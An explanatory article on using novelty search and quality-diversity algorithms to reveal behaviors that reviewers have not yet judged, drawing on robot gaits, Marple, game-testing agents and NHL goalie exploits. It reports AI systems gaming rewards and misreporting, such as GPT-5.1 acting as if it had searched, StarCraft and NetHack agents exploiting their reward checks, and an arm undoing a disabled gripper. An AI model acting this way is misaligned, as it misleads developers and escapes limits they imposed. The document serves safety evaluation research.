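# Using diversity-seeking search to surface behaviors humans have not yet judged

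## How diversity-seeking search works and what it could show a reviewer

Diversity-seeking search is a family of algorithms that collect many different solutions to a problem, while ordinary optimization looks for the single best one. It comes from evolutionary computation, which develops programs, designs and robot controllers through random change and selection. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced the first of these algorithms, novelty search, which selects candidates for being unlike earlier ones and ignores how well they do their task. Quality-diversity algorithms followed a few years later. They also select for difference, but keep the best solution of each kind. Most people use these methods to build something. A walking robot with a collection of gaits, for instance, can switch to one that spares a damaged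 leg. But a person can also look through such a collection, which makes the methods interesting to anyone who has to decide, before an AI system goes into use, whether the things it might do are acceptable.

### What people get to judge

People can judge only behavior they have seen or thought of, and ordinary training and testing show them little of a model's behavior. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a typical evaluation set for a language model holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Developers also tend to pick prompts they already expect to cause trouble, so a misbehavior that nobody thought to write a prompt for can go undetected before release.

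*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a habit of OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 could have been caught before release. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic and behaved as if it had run a search, a habit the researchers call calculator hacking. They took real ChatGPT conversations with the identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit of those replies would have surfaced the habit. But this was one fairly common behavior, and the method is likely to miss very rare ones. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. OpenAI also encountered unexpected failures after GPT-5.1. It reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon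 models* (2026) that it paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing novel failures that its existing tests had not captured.

Optimization also hides possibilities, because a search for the best score discards whatever scores lower. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes an earlier project, which Clune worked on, that evolved soft-bodied robots from four materials, one of them stiff like bone. The team wanted to see robots that used this material and tried many settings to encourage them, but the optimizer rarely produced any, so those runs could not show what a good bony robot would look like.

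A behavior is unjudged if no human has yet decided whether it is acceptable, which is different from being unexpected or harmful. Suppose an office cleaning robot works while people are still at their desks. Its makers could have predicted this, and it may bother no one, but the behavior is unjudged until somebody decides. Unexpected behavior can be easy to judge. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, retells an example from Karl Sims's 1994 work on virtual creatures. Sims rewarded forward motion, hoping for creatures that could walk, and got tall rigid bodies that toppled forward. This was a surprise, but it harmed no one and was an obvious failure once seen. Harmful behavior can also be familiar. A stock example in AI safety is a robot that smashes a valuable vase on its way across the room, which people foresaw and condemned in advance.

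Before release, nobody had anticipated or judged calculator hacking, and it was at least mildly harmful. A reviewer would most like to find cases like this. A search can look for diverse behaviors and leave people to judge them, but it can't target these cases directly because nobody can write a test for a behavior they haven't foreseen.

### Novelty search

Before running novelty search, the user has to choose a behavior descriptor, which is the set of measurements or categories used to tell whether two behaviors differ. In the maze experiments in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), the descriptor is the spot where a robot ends up. The candidates are policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions.

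1. Generate a population of random policies, run each one and record its behavior.
2. Give every policy a novelty score, which measures how far its behavior lies from the most similar behaviors on record.
3. Save novel policies in a permanent archive, and breed the next population from the highest scorers by copying them with small random changes.
4. Run the new policies and go back to step 2, until the computing budget runs out.

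The novelty score of a behavior x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbors:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the most similar behavior on record, μ₂ is the next most similar, and so on. The user chooses the distance measure, dist, and experimenters set k by trial and error. These neighbors come from both the archive and the current population, so ten copies of the same new trick do not all count as new. The archive keeps the search from returning to behaviors it has already found.

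If k = 2 and three earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), in meters, a new robot that stops at (1, 1) is 1 meter from each of its two nearest neighbors, so it scores 1. A robot that stops at (4, 3) is 4.24 and 4.47 meters from its two nearest neighbors, so it scores the average, 4.36. The search breeds from the second robot because it scores higher. The score doesn't depend on whether (4, 3) is the exit or a dead end.

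Novelty search often reaches a goal even though it doesn't reward progress toward it. Rewarding a two-legged robot for distance may produce one that has learned to fall as far forward as possible. Novelty search rewards falling only until the population has used up the different ways to fall; after that, a robot has to stay upright to do anything new. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, the best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 meters, compared with 6.8 for the best gait from a search that rewarded distance. In a hard maze, novelty search reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit reached it in 3 of 40. On 360 random mazes, novelty search did best overall, but no method reliably solved many of the mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 steps.

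Maze results also somewhat overstate how well the method works in general. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, note that a robot that keeps finding new places to stop must eventually stop at the exit, and most kinds of difference that people care about are less closely tied to success. The fairly narrow but useful lesson for a reviewer is that a search optimizing for a score can spend whole runs without reaching large parts of what a system can do.

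The drawback of novelty search is that it does not select for quality. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (Paolo, 2022) notes that it improves the diversity of what it finds but not the performance. Anyone looking through such an archive would therefore see many failed behaviors, such as different ways of falling over.

### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for a varied collection of solutions, each of which scores well compared with similar ones. Mouret and Clune describe its standard algorithm, MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), in full. The user picks a score and a few descriptor axes, then divides each axis into intervals to form a grid of cells. For robot bodies, the score might be speed and the axes might be height and weight.

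1. Generate some random solutions, run each one, and measure its score and its descriptor. Put each in the cell where its descriptor falls; if several land in one cell, keep the best.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a randomly altered copy of the solution in it.
3. Run the copy and measure it in the same way.
4. If the copy's cell is empty, store it there. If the cell has an occupant, the copy replaces it only by scoring strictly higher. Discard the loser.
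5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

The solution that occupies a cell is called its elite. Candidates compete only within their own cell, so the fastest heavy robot is kept even if a light one is faster. Pugh and colleagues note that this assumes every part of the behavior space matters equally. That is arguably the right starting point for a reviewer who doesn't yet know which part contains problems.

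Two numbers summarize a finished archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution, and the QD-score is the sum of the elites' scores, with an empty cell counting as zero. Because the user defines the grid, coverage doesn't measure the share of all possible behavior that the search found. Mouret and Clune compute coverage slightly differently, leaving out cells that no solution could fill. The QD-score combines breadth and quality, so ten mediocre elites can have the same total as five excellent ones.

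### A delivery robot on a three-by-three grid

For example, a robot might carry parcels through an office building and be scored on how many out of 100 it delivers on time. One axis of the grid is route length, grouped as short (under 100 meters), medium (100 to 150) or long (over 150). The other axis is how close the robot comes to people, grouped as far (never within 2 meters), near (1 to 2 meters at the closest) or close (under 1 meter). The search tries five policies in turn. A, B and C are random, D is an altered copy of B, and E is an altered copy of A.

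| Policy | Route | Closest pass | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 m | 2.5 m | 70 | The medium/far cell is empty, so A stays |
| B | 80 m | 0.4 m | 90 | The short/close cell is empty, so B stays |
| C | 130 m | 3.0 m | 60 | A holds the same cell with 70, so C goes |
| D | 90 m | 0.6 m | 95 | D beats B's 90 and takes the cell; B goes |
| E | 190 m | 1.5 m | 40 | The long/near cell is empty, so E stays |

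At the end, a reviewer would open this archive:

| | Short route | Medium route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from people | empty | A (70) | empty |
| Near people | empty | empty | E (40) |
| Close to people | D (95) | empty | empty |

Coverage is three cells in nine, or 33 percent, and the QD-score is 70 + 40 + 95 = 205.

An ordinary optimizer would have returned only D, which delivers the most parcels on time but passes within 60 centimeters of people. The grid shows D next to A, which keeps well clear of everyone but delivers 25 fewer parcels on time. The reviewer can then decide whether those extra on-time deliveries are worth making someone jump aside in a corridor. E scores worst of the five, but the search keeps it because nothing else landed in its cell. Perhaps its longer route goes through a kitchen, in which case the reviewer could decide whether robots should be allowed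 there, which nobody has yet done.

The reviewer can also miss behaviors that the grid's axes don't capture. Suppose C tended to wait in front of a fire exit. The grid has no axis for fire exits and C delivered fewer parcels than A, so the search discarded C before anyone saw it. The empty cells are also ambiguous. There may be no short route through the building that avoids people, or there may be one that five tries didn't find.

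Real archives are larger. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) uses a grid of 50 by 50 cells for simulated robots and evaluates 200,000 candidates in each run. At most 2,500 can remain, one per cell, so the search discards at least 79 of every 80 candidates before a person could look at any.

### Policies, situations and imagined trajectories

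The candidates so far have been policies, meaning different rules for acting, with the robot and building kept the same. Bendib and colleagues also search over policies, by varying a code of 50 numbers that controls the behavior of a model trained on many recorded movements. Searching directly over a neural network's weights is much harder because random changes to them almost never produce coherent behavior. In the hardest tasks Bendib and colleagues tested, every method that searched this way found almost nothing. An archive with few entries may therefore reflect a weak search rather than a well-behaved robot. An archive of policies shows a reviewer what a given body or training method could lead to, but it may not include the policy that a company ships.

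One can also hold a single trained policy fixed and search over the situations it faces. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) does this for a robot that shares control with a person. The grid now holds scenarios. If the purpose is to find failures, the score measures how badly things go, and each elite is the worst case of its kind that the search has found. This comes closer to what a reviewer needs, because the system under test is the one that people will meet. The conversation replays of Williams and colleagues also vary the situation around a fixed model, but there each kind of situation appears about as often as it does in real use. A diversity search gives rare and common situations alike their own cells, so the archive does not show how often a behavior will occur.

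A search can also cover trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, that a learned model of the world predicts but no one carries out. Lehman compares this to people who imagine a new plan and drop it if they foresee a catastrophe. This is useful where acting is dangerous. Williams and colleagues remark that running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the very harm the test is meant to forecast. For coding tasks, they used a second language model to simulate the responses from the first model's tools. When the simulator had enough background material, another model trying to distinguish the simulated run from the real one was wrong 49.5 percent of the time, which is about chance. That is encouraging, but a learned model can still predict a failure that could never happen or miss one that would.

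### Lehman's proposal

Eleven years after helping to invent novelty search, Lehman suggested using such methods for safety. His chapter relates evolutionary computation to each of five kinds of accident risk listed in a well-known 2016 paper. He proposes that quality-diversity and open-ended search might generate varied test scenarios and so expose rare but important failures that would otherwise be missed. Open-ended search has no final goal and keeps producing new and interesting things for as long as it runs. Natural evolution is the usual model for it.

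He ties the idea mainly to distributional shift, where a system encounters situations unlike those it trained on. Nobody can list all such situations in advance, but an algorithm that is good at producing variety could find some of those missed. His main evidence is a 2015 experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in which a single quality-diversity run found a varied set of images that reliably fooled a vision network. He suggests evolving scenarios to stress-test robots in the same way, and using programs that endlessly generate new training environments as test suites for fixed policies.

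The chapter proposed this idea but did not test it, and it also contains a reason for caution. Simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics usually have little besides walls and a goal, so side effects such as a broken vase are often impossible, and a search cannot find them.

The chapter discusses human judgment separately, under scalable oversight. The most accurate information about whether a behavior is acceptable takes too much effort to collect to guide a search. For example, someone has to test the carpet before and after to know whether a cleaning robot has really cleaned it. A quick glance takes less effort, but a robot trained on quick glances may learn to sweep the mess under the rug. Having people choose the parents of every generation is also hard to sustain, because the work is monotonous and they tire. As a remedy, Lehman looks mostly to surrogate models, which learn to predict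 the judgments that are hard to obtain and can identify the cases that most need a real one.

The two ideas fit together, although he does not combine them. If human judgment is too slow to guide the search, quick measurements can guide it instead, and people can spend their time reviewing the resulting archive. Whether this saves enough time depends on the grid. At one minute per behavior, a full archive of 2,500 cells takes about 42 hours to review. Adding a third axis with 50 intervals increases the archive to 125,000 cells, which would take one person more than 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. A coarser grid takes less time to review but discards more fire-exit cases.

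The question is whether diversity-seeking search finds behaviors that people would otherwise miss, without giving them more to review than they can manage. Answering it requires a specific comparison, such as ordinary testing or random sampling with the same budget. Random sampling can be a strong baseline. When Mouret and Clune compared four methods on a task with small neural networks, MAP-Elites filled the most cells, but random sampling came second, ahead of a version of novelty search built to find diverse, high-scoring solutions.

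## A walking robot and the gait its designers thought impossible

In a project from the 2010s, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after it broke a leg. They used a diversity-seeking search, which found a behavior they had assumed was impossible.

Engineers usually prepare a robot for damage by giving it sensors to diagnose its faults and a plan for each fault. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) point out that this fails when the diagnosis is wrong or nobody has written a suitable plan. An injured dog tries different limps until it finds one that hurts less. The researchers wanted their robot to do something similar, so before any damage they used a simulator to build a large archive of ways to walk.

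### Building the archive

The robot has 18 motors, three to a leg. Thirty-six numbers, six per leg, define each gait by setting how far the joints swing, when, and for how long. Each number can take 21 values, which allows more than 10⁴⁷ combinations.

The team searched them with MAP-Elites and scored each one by the distance the robot covered in five seconds. The behavior descriptor was the share of time that each leg touched the ground. The simulator checked every leg for contact every 30 milliseconds, and the team sorted each leg's share into one of five levels (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent). With six legs, this gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A gait that keeps every foot down half the time goes into the cell with 50 percent for all six legs, and a gait that always holds one leg in the air has a zero for that leg.

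Each run tried 40 million gaits and took about two weeks on a 16-core computer. About 13,000 gaits remained at the end, roughly one for every 3,000 tried.

With 20 million evaluations each, MAP-Elites filled 83 percent of this grid and random sampling, which came second to it in Mouret and Clune's comparison, filled 55 percent. But the gaits from random sampling were much slower, averaging 0.06 meters per second against 0.22 for MAP-Elites, so a person looking through the random archive would mostly see robots that barely move.

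### Choosing a new gait after damage

The speeds in the archive come from an undamaged robot, so many of them are wrong once a leg breaks. The robot corrects them by testing a few gaits. Its algorithm, a form of Bayesian optimization, starts with the recorded speed of each gait as a prediction and attaches an uncertainty to it. The next gait to test is the gait x with the highest value of

μ(x) + κ · σ(x)

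Here μ(x) is the predicted speed, σ(x) is the uncertainty, and κ is a constant that sets how strongly to favor uncertain gaits. Each test also changes the predictions for gaits with similar patterns of foot contact.

Suppose the archive lists a gait at 0.30 meters per second that relies on the middle left leg, but the robot has lost that leg. The robot tries the gait and reaches only 0.05. The algorithm then lowers its predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg, and the robot may next try one that hardly uses it. Testing stops when some gait has reached at least 90 percent of the highest speed the algorithm still predicts for any gait in the archive.

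When the physical robot was missing one leg, a standard hand-designed gait moved it at 0.04 meters per second, while the gaits it found had a median speed of 0.21. Across four kinds of damage, from a shortened leg to two missing legs, the robot recovered in a median of eight trials and 66 seconds.

Most of the method's performance comes from the archive. In a simulated test, the researchers replaced the careful choice of gaits with random picks from the archive. The best of 17 picks still had a median speed of 0.21 meters per second, compared with 0.26 for the full method. Two standard learning methods that worked directly on the 36 numbers found no working gait in 17 trials. A typical entry in the archive is a competent way of walking, which also helps anyone who wants to look through such an archive.

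### Walking without feet

One cell in the grid has a zero for all six feet, meaning that none of them touches the ground. It exists only because the grid includes every combination, and the team expected it to stay empty, since a robot presumably has to put a foot down to walk. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the search filled it anyway. When the puzzled researchers played the video, they saw that the simulated robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows, with its feet in the air.

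The robot begins each trial on its feet, but the researchers excluded the first few tenths of a second because they wanted to measure the gait once it had settled into a rhythm. After that, no foot touches the ground. All four members of the robot team co-wrote the 2018 paper, so the account is first-hand.

A search for the fastest gait would have returned the elbow-walking gait only if it were the fastest. Looking at the runners-up would probably not have helped much, because the top few gaits in the archive are likely to be very similar, as Clune notes in slides about the project. In the grid, the elbow-walker competed only with other gaits that never put a foot down.

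Ordinary optimization could also have found this gait, but only if someone had asked for the fastest gait in which no foot touches the ground. Nobody would have bothered, because the designers thought it was impossible. Building the grid amounted to making 15,625 such requests, including ones that didn't seem worth making.

The grid also made the surprise easy to spot. The team expected one cell to stay empty and could see that it had been filled. They didn't need to watch all 13,000 gaits, which would have taken more than 200 hours at a minute each. But this shortcut works only when a result contradicts what people expected of the grid. Nobody would have had a particular reason to watch an equally odd gait in a cell that everyone expected to be filled.

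The team also tried ten other descriptors, including the tilt of the body and the energy each leg uses, and even sets of six measurements drawn at random from a list of 63. The choice made little difference to how well the robot recovered from damage. After 17 trials, median speeds were all within 17 percent of the original result. But the choice could make a big difference to a reviewer, because a grid based on energy might contain the same upside-down robot in a cell that looked ordinary.

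A descriptor can also be so crude that the archive leaves out a behavior someone needs. Cully and colleagues tested a robot arm with 14 kinds of damage, describing each behavior only by where the gripper ended up. In two cases, the archive lacked the movements that would have compensated for the damage. The researchers attribute this mainly to the descriptor.

The search found the elbow gait but left open whether it was acceptable. The physical robot has a depth camera on top, so walking on its back may well mean walking on the camera. An owner might object to that in normal use but welcome it if the robot had no working feet left.

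Lehman and colleagues describe a similar surprise in another experiment, where MAP-Elites searched for ways a robot arm could move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The experimenters then disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found movements that hit the box in a way that forced the gripper's fingers open, so the arm could hold the box firmly and carry it around. This case is closer to what a safety reviewer worries about, because the search undid a restriction that people had imposed on purpose.

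*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection of anecdotes, describes a third case, involving a simulated two-legged humanoid. Trials with such robots normally end when the torso drops too low, which saves computing time. Batra and colleagues removed this rule and ran a diversity-seeking method whose descriptor was again the share of time each foot spends on the ground. They too assumed that the robot could not move without its feet touching the ground. The humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. The usual rule would have ended the trial at the fall, and the search would never have found this gait. The behaviors a search can reveal therefore also depend on when the experimenters end a trial.

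### Exploits from ordinary optimization

The collection by Dharna and colleagues contains 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working with them, 16 of them newly documented. By a rough count, only four involve a search for variety or a reward for novelty. In many of the others, a system trained only to maximize reward found a loophole.

In StarCraft II, a war game, researchers trained agents to command small groups of units. The reward rose during training, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the agents' behavior, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled the units. There, the game's built-in AI took over and fought well enough to collect the reward. The team fixed this by changing what happens at the boundary.

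In another new account, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed, but this agent succeeded 40 percent of the time. When the researchers analyzed its games, they found that it was spending its time on the first level, hunting for a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating the mold makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. Often one eventually looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted this as success.

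An extra reward, based on a language model's judgments of what counts as progress in the game, helped the NetHack agent explore. The researchers suspect that this helped it reach a trick that earlier agents had missed. But they didn't train it to produce a variety of behaviors.

In a third account, experts could judge the behavior only after it had happened on a real machine. Researchers trained a controller to hold hot plasma steady inside a fusion reactor by adjusting the reactor's magnetic coils. It succeeded, to the surprise of the physicists who ran the reactor, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put a lot of mechanical strain on the equipment. Nobody had thought to forbid this, because no human engineer would have used the coils that way. The physicists agreed that the control strategy was new and asked the team not to use it again. The team then removed the controller's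 access to those coils and retrained it.

In the older collection, Lehman and colleagues similarly write that badly specified scores are probably the most common source of surprise in their field. In one example, a researcher wanted virtual creatures to jump and scored them on how far their lowest part rose from the ground. Some creatures suddenly scored nearly ten times better. On screen, they turned out to be tall poles with heavy heads, and they toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

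Ordinary training finds loopholes like these because they raise the reward, so a separate search for diversity may add little. The stronger reason to search for diversity is that it can also find behaviors that don't get the highest score. The elbow-walker could have been slow and still kept its place in the archive. A reviewer might care about a slow or clumsy behavior because a small change to the reward, or an unusual situation, could make it the best one available.

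People also notice the two kinds of surprise in different ways. With an optimizer, the clue is often a score that looks too good, as with the jumping creatures. There was no such clue with the StarCraft agents, because their reward rose as the researchers had hoped. In an archive, researchers may notice a filled cell that they expected to be empty, even when its score is unremarkable.

Rewarding difference creates its own loopholes. In three of the four accounts that involve variety or novelty, the system exploited the measure meant to guide it. One agent, which played the video game Pokémon Red, received a reward whenever the screen looked different enough from earlier screens. It quickly left its starting room, but then it stayed in the first town, where the animated flowers and water kept producing new images. The programmer looked at where the agent was stuck, worked out why, and raised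 the threshold for what counted as new. The agent then explored the rest of the map. A large archive can have the same problem if its descriptor registers differences that no person cares about.

Neither collection shows whether searching for diversity finds more unforeseen behavior than ordinary optimization does for the same effort. Answering that requires an experiment, such as the comparison of novelty-seeking and reward-seeking queries in a project called ReQueST.

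### How far the anecdotes go

A single video of a robot walking on its elbows proves that such a gait exists, at least in that simulator. Both collections are good evidence of this kind, since many of the accounts come from the people who ran the experiments. They show that capable researchers working on ordinary projects have missed loopholes that look obvious afterwards.

We can't tell from these stories how often this happens because of how the editors gathered them. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which an AI surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe, and contacted some researchers directly because they had told such stories before. Neither group collected uneventful runs, so we can't calculate a rate. In the case of the elbow-walker, Cully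 and colleagues built eight archives independently with the foot-contact descriptor, but the later account omits how many of them had a robot in the zero-contact cell.

Dharna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that unexpected behavior is commonplace in modern AI. They may well be right, but 26 hand-picked stories cannot show it. The true rate could also be higher than the published record suggests. Lehman and colleagues note that papers usually report only the final, successful experiments, so many exploits probably go unreported because someone fixes the bug and reruns the experiment. They suggest surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them. This would give a better estimate but would still miss exploits that nobody noticed.

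## Searching software and games for behavior nobody specified

The researchers who found the elbow-walking gait were trying to help a damaged robot. Software engineers and game testers have also used diversity-seeking search specifically to find system behavior that nobody specified.

### Marple and latent behavior

Engineers often check a software design before anyone writes the code. They draw the design in UML, a standard notation for diagrams that show the states each part can be in and the events that move it between states. A program called a model checker then tests whether a requirement holds on every possible run of the design.

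Requirements of this kind often use linear temporal logic, which adds "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Cheng (2012), in *Model-Driven Development of High-Assurance Dynamically Adaptive Systems*, gives an example for a robot that assists elderly people. Whenever the robot detects an obstacle, it must eventually stop its wheels and suspend navigation:

□ (obstacle → ◇ (wheels stopped and navigation suspended))

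Here □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". A design can meet this requirement and still behave badly. A robot could hit a chair, push it down the corridor and then stop without violating the formula, because "eventually" sets no deadline. McKinley, Cheng and colleagues (2011), in *Applying evolutionary computation to mitigate uncertainty in dynamically-adaptive, high-assurance middleware*, use the term latent behavior for behavior that is unexpected and possibly unwanted but breaks no requirement, so checking the known requirements won't reveal it.

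Marple, a tool from Cheng's group at Michigan State University, works in the opposite direction. It looks for statements that are true of a design and gives them to a developer, who decides whether they ought to be true. It uses novelty search:

1. Take a common pattern of requirement with blanks in it, such as "whenever P, eventually Q", and fill the blanks with conditions built from the variables and operations in the design.
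2. Use a model checker called Spin to assess how novel the resulting property is. A property that opens up a new region of the design's state space gets a higher score.
3. Alter and recombine the high scorers, which makes the search look harder at the new region, and return to step 2.

Conditions can contain "and" and "or", so there are far too many to try. Most true statements about a design are dull, and a search that isn't pushed toward new regions could return many versions of a trivial one like "the door is either locked or unlocked".

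When Spin confirms a property, that property holds on every run of the model, whereas a gait in the walking robot's archive shows only what happened in one trial. Developers have to change the design to remove a property they dislike, but they can make one they like a written requirement, which protects it from later changes.

Cheng's group tried Marple on models of a robot navigation system and a car's door locks, and found unwanted behavior in both. Suppose the search found that whenever someone unlocks the car but doesn't open a door, the doors eventually lock again. The developer would have to decide whether this behavior is wanted. Many owners would want it because it protects a car they unlocked by accident, but it could also lock the keys and a small child inside. The developer can read the property in a few seconds, and may never have thought about the second case.

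A later study with an industrial partner applied Marple to four major electronic subsystems of a vehicle and exposed serious errors that ordinary code generation and testing had missed. McKinley and colleagues say engineers would otherwise have found these errors during integration testing, after building a prototype. So Marple's value in this case was in finding the errors earlier, and the study doesn't show that people would never have found them. Marple also analyzes only the model, so if the diagrams leave out how long a lock's motor takes to turn, no property can include that time.

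### Does novelty lead to bugs?

Griffin, Stepney and Vidamour (2023), in *DebugNS*, make a general argument for hunting bugs this way:

1. Bugs are behaviors that are both unexpected and incorrect.
2. Novelty search finds a range of novel behaviors.
3. Some novel behaviors are unexpected.

They conclude that novelty search can find bugs in simulation software. This is plausible, but the premises don't guarantee it. A traffic simulator might have a single bug, which makes every car burn 10 percent too much fuel. A novelty search over traffic patterns could find a kind of jam that nobody expected but that also happens on real roads. All three premises would hold, but the search would not have found the bug, because the fuel error is present in every run and so doesn't make any run look unusual.

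The argument also depends on some behaviors being novel (unlike those already in the archive), unexpected (unlike what a person had in mind) and incorrect all at once. This is probably true of most large programs, since programmers test the common cases most and errors remain in the uncommon ones. But it would show only that the search can find a bug. A tester choosing between methods needs to know whether bugs are more common among novel behaviors than among those random testing would produce for the same effort. Early in a run, even the most ordinary behavior is novel, because the archive contains little to compare it with.

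LOKI, another tool from the Michigan State group, provides some evidence for the missing premise. It applies novelty search to the conditions a system faces. In one test, the system was a simulated car with adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and collision avoidance. Under one combination of conditions, the car hit the vehicle in front, left its lane because of the collision, and then hit the same vehicle repeatedly while trying to return. McKinley and colleagues report that undesirable behavior like this often had high novelty scores.

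However, LOKI measures the difference between two runs by how well the car met each of its requirements. If the car meets them under most conditions, a crash will look unusual, so the link between novelty and error is partly built into the descriptor. Under the same descriptor, the robot pushing a chair down the corridor would not stand out, because it meets its requirement.

Griffin and colleagues use the example of RingSim, a simulator of networks of tiny magnetic wires, which shows how hard it can be to judge a novel behavior. The program represents the boundaries between differently magnetized regions as moving agents that respond to an outside field and interact partly by chance (Vidamour, Venkat and Swindells, 2025, *RingSim*). If a search turned up an odd pattern, somebody would have to decide whether it was a programming error or real magnetism. Rerunning the whole case in a more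 detailed general-purpose simulator isn't practical, because those tools can't handle the areas and durations that RingSim covers. Two runs can also differ by chance without either being wrong.

### Curious agents on a game map

Game designers usually find it easier to judge unspecified behavior, because they know what the walls in their maps are for. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) built a test map at the game company Electronic Arts, measuring 500 by 500 meters and full of jumps, elevators and climbable walls. They then trained 320 agents at once to explore it, using the agents only as a means of testing the map.

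The agents earned nothing for winning. Each received a reward for reaching a place that the group had seldom visited:

R = 0.5 · (1 − N/500)

N is the number of visits to that place so far, and any position within 5 meters of a recorded point counts as a visit to the nearest one. The first visit earns a reward of 0.499, the 250th earns 0.25, and the 500th earns nothing. Reinforcement learning adjusts a single policy shared by all the agents, rather than breeding a population of policies, and the shrinking reward pushes that policy toward less-visited places. After a minute of play, each agent restarts from a recorded point, usually one with few visits.

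The team estimated that a player could reach about 25,000 such points, and the agents covered 90 percent of them in roughly 24 hours. The researchers also ran agents that used the same restarts but acted at random, which tested how much of the success came from the restarts alone. The random agents reached only the easy areas and failed at challenges that required a series of jumps and climbs, even with extra time. Random sampling had filled more than half of the walking robot's grid, but it is a much weaker baseline when reaching a new place takes a long sequence of correct moves.

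A designer can't see what is wrong from coverage alone, so before training they draw a boundary around the playable area and can also mark regions of interest, including ones that should be out of reach. The software saves an agent's path only if it crosses the boundary or the edge of a marked region far from earlier crossings. If a thousand agents leave through the same hole in a wall, the designer sees only one path.

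The saved paths revealed a piece of wall that agents could walk through, one of the faults the researchers had planted. The researchers also found faults they hadn't planted. In one spot, agents got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky and out of the map, so the team closed the gap. In another, the walls at a corner sloped just enough for agents to climb to a platform that players should have reached only by elevator. The designers believed one region was sealed, but it had a way in. The team also counted how many episodes ended in each place, which exposed every sticky surface they had planted and one unintended gap where agents got trapped.

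The accidental faults are better evidence than the planted ones, because researchers who plant a bug know what kind their method can catch. The evidence is still limited, because the team built this map for the study and compared the agents with random play, not with human testers.

The reward also depends only on position, so an agent gets no extra reward for passing a character whose head is stuck in a wall. Other projects add a separate bug detector. *Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA* (2026) pairs an agent that tries to cover the whole level with a model that checks the resulting images for objects passing through each other. An earlier system, Wuji, combined evolutionary search with reinforcement learning and detected bugs using four rules based on 1,349 real bugs. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*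 (2026), Wuji found three new bugs that developers confirmed, in tests that included two commercial combat games. But rules based on past bugs are likely to miss new kinds of bugs.

Covering more of a game gives more chances to find a fault but doesn't guarantee finding one. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, found that several curious agents working together covered more of a 3D game than one agent did, on three measures and in less time. An agent can still reach the right place without doing what triggers the bug. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes agents based on language models that found four previously unknown bugs in an online role-playing game. One depended on location and let a character fall through walls and floors into empty space. Another froze the game when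 an agent used a particular on-screen button, which testing agents with a rigid way of interacting would not have tried.

### Many ways to beat a goalie

A curious agent visits many places but doesn't necessarily get good at anything. Testers of the ice hockey game NHL 26, also from Electronic Arts, needed agents that were good at scoring to find shots that beat the computer-controlled goalie too easily. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) first trained 20 agents separately with ordinary reinforcement learning. Nine learned the same snap shot from the left, and eleven learned the same backhand from the right. Developers would probably have had to fix the goalie's response to those two shots and train again to see a third strategy.

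The team's own method, RAID, trains agents one after another and changes the reward each time. When an agent stops improving, it scores 100 goals, and the software records its average shooting position and most common type of shot. Later agents get no reward for using that type of shot within 2 meters of that position, but they can still earn one for a different shot from there or the same shot from elsewhere.

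The game's developers helped choose this rule. A tester who wants fewer, more distinct results can widen the circle to 4 meters. Testers can also start the list with shots they have already approved, or with known exploits that are not yet fixed, to direct the search toward shots nobody has judged yet.

Ordinary training found two strategies. Ten rounds of RAID, using half as many agents, took 14 hours and found ten, including those two. A 30-round run took two days and found 19 strategies that scored often enough to keep, but only three came from the last 11 rounds. When the team first showed its results to the developers, six strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The experiment used an old version of the game in which those exploits still worked. The six matches show that RAID can find the kind of exploit good testers find, but not that it can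 find exploits they miss.

Some agents did surprise the researchers by scoring without taking a shot. The software recorded a strategy only when an agent shot the puck, so it missed these goals at first, and the team had to correct its definition of a strategy.

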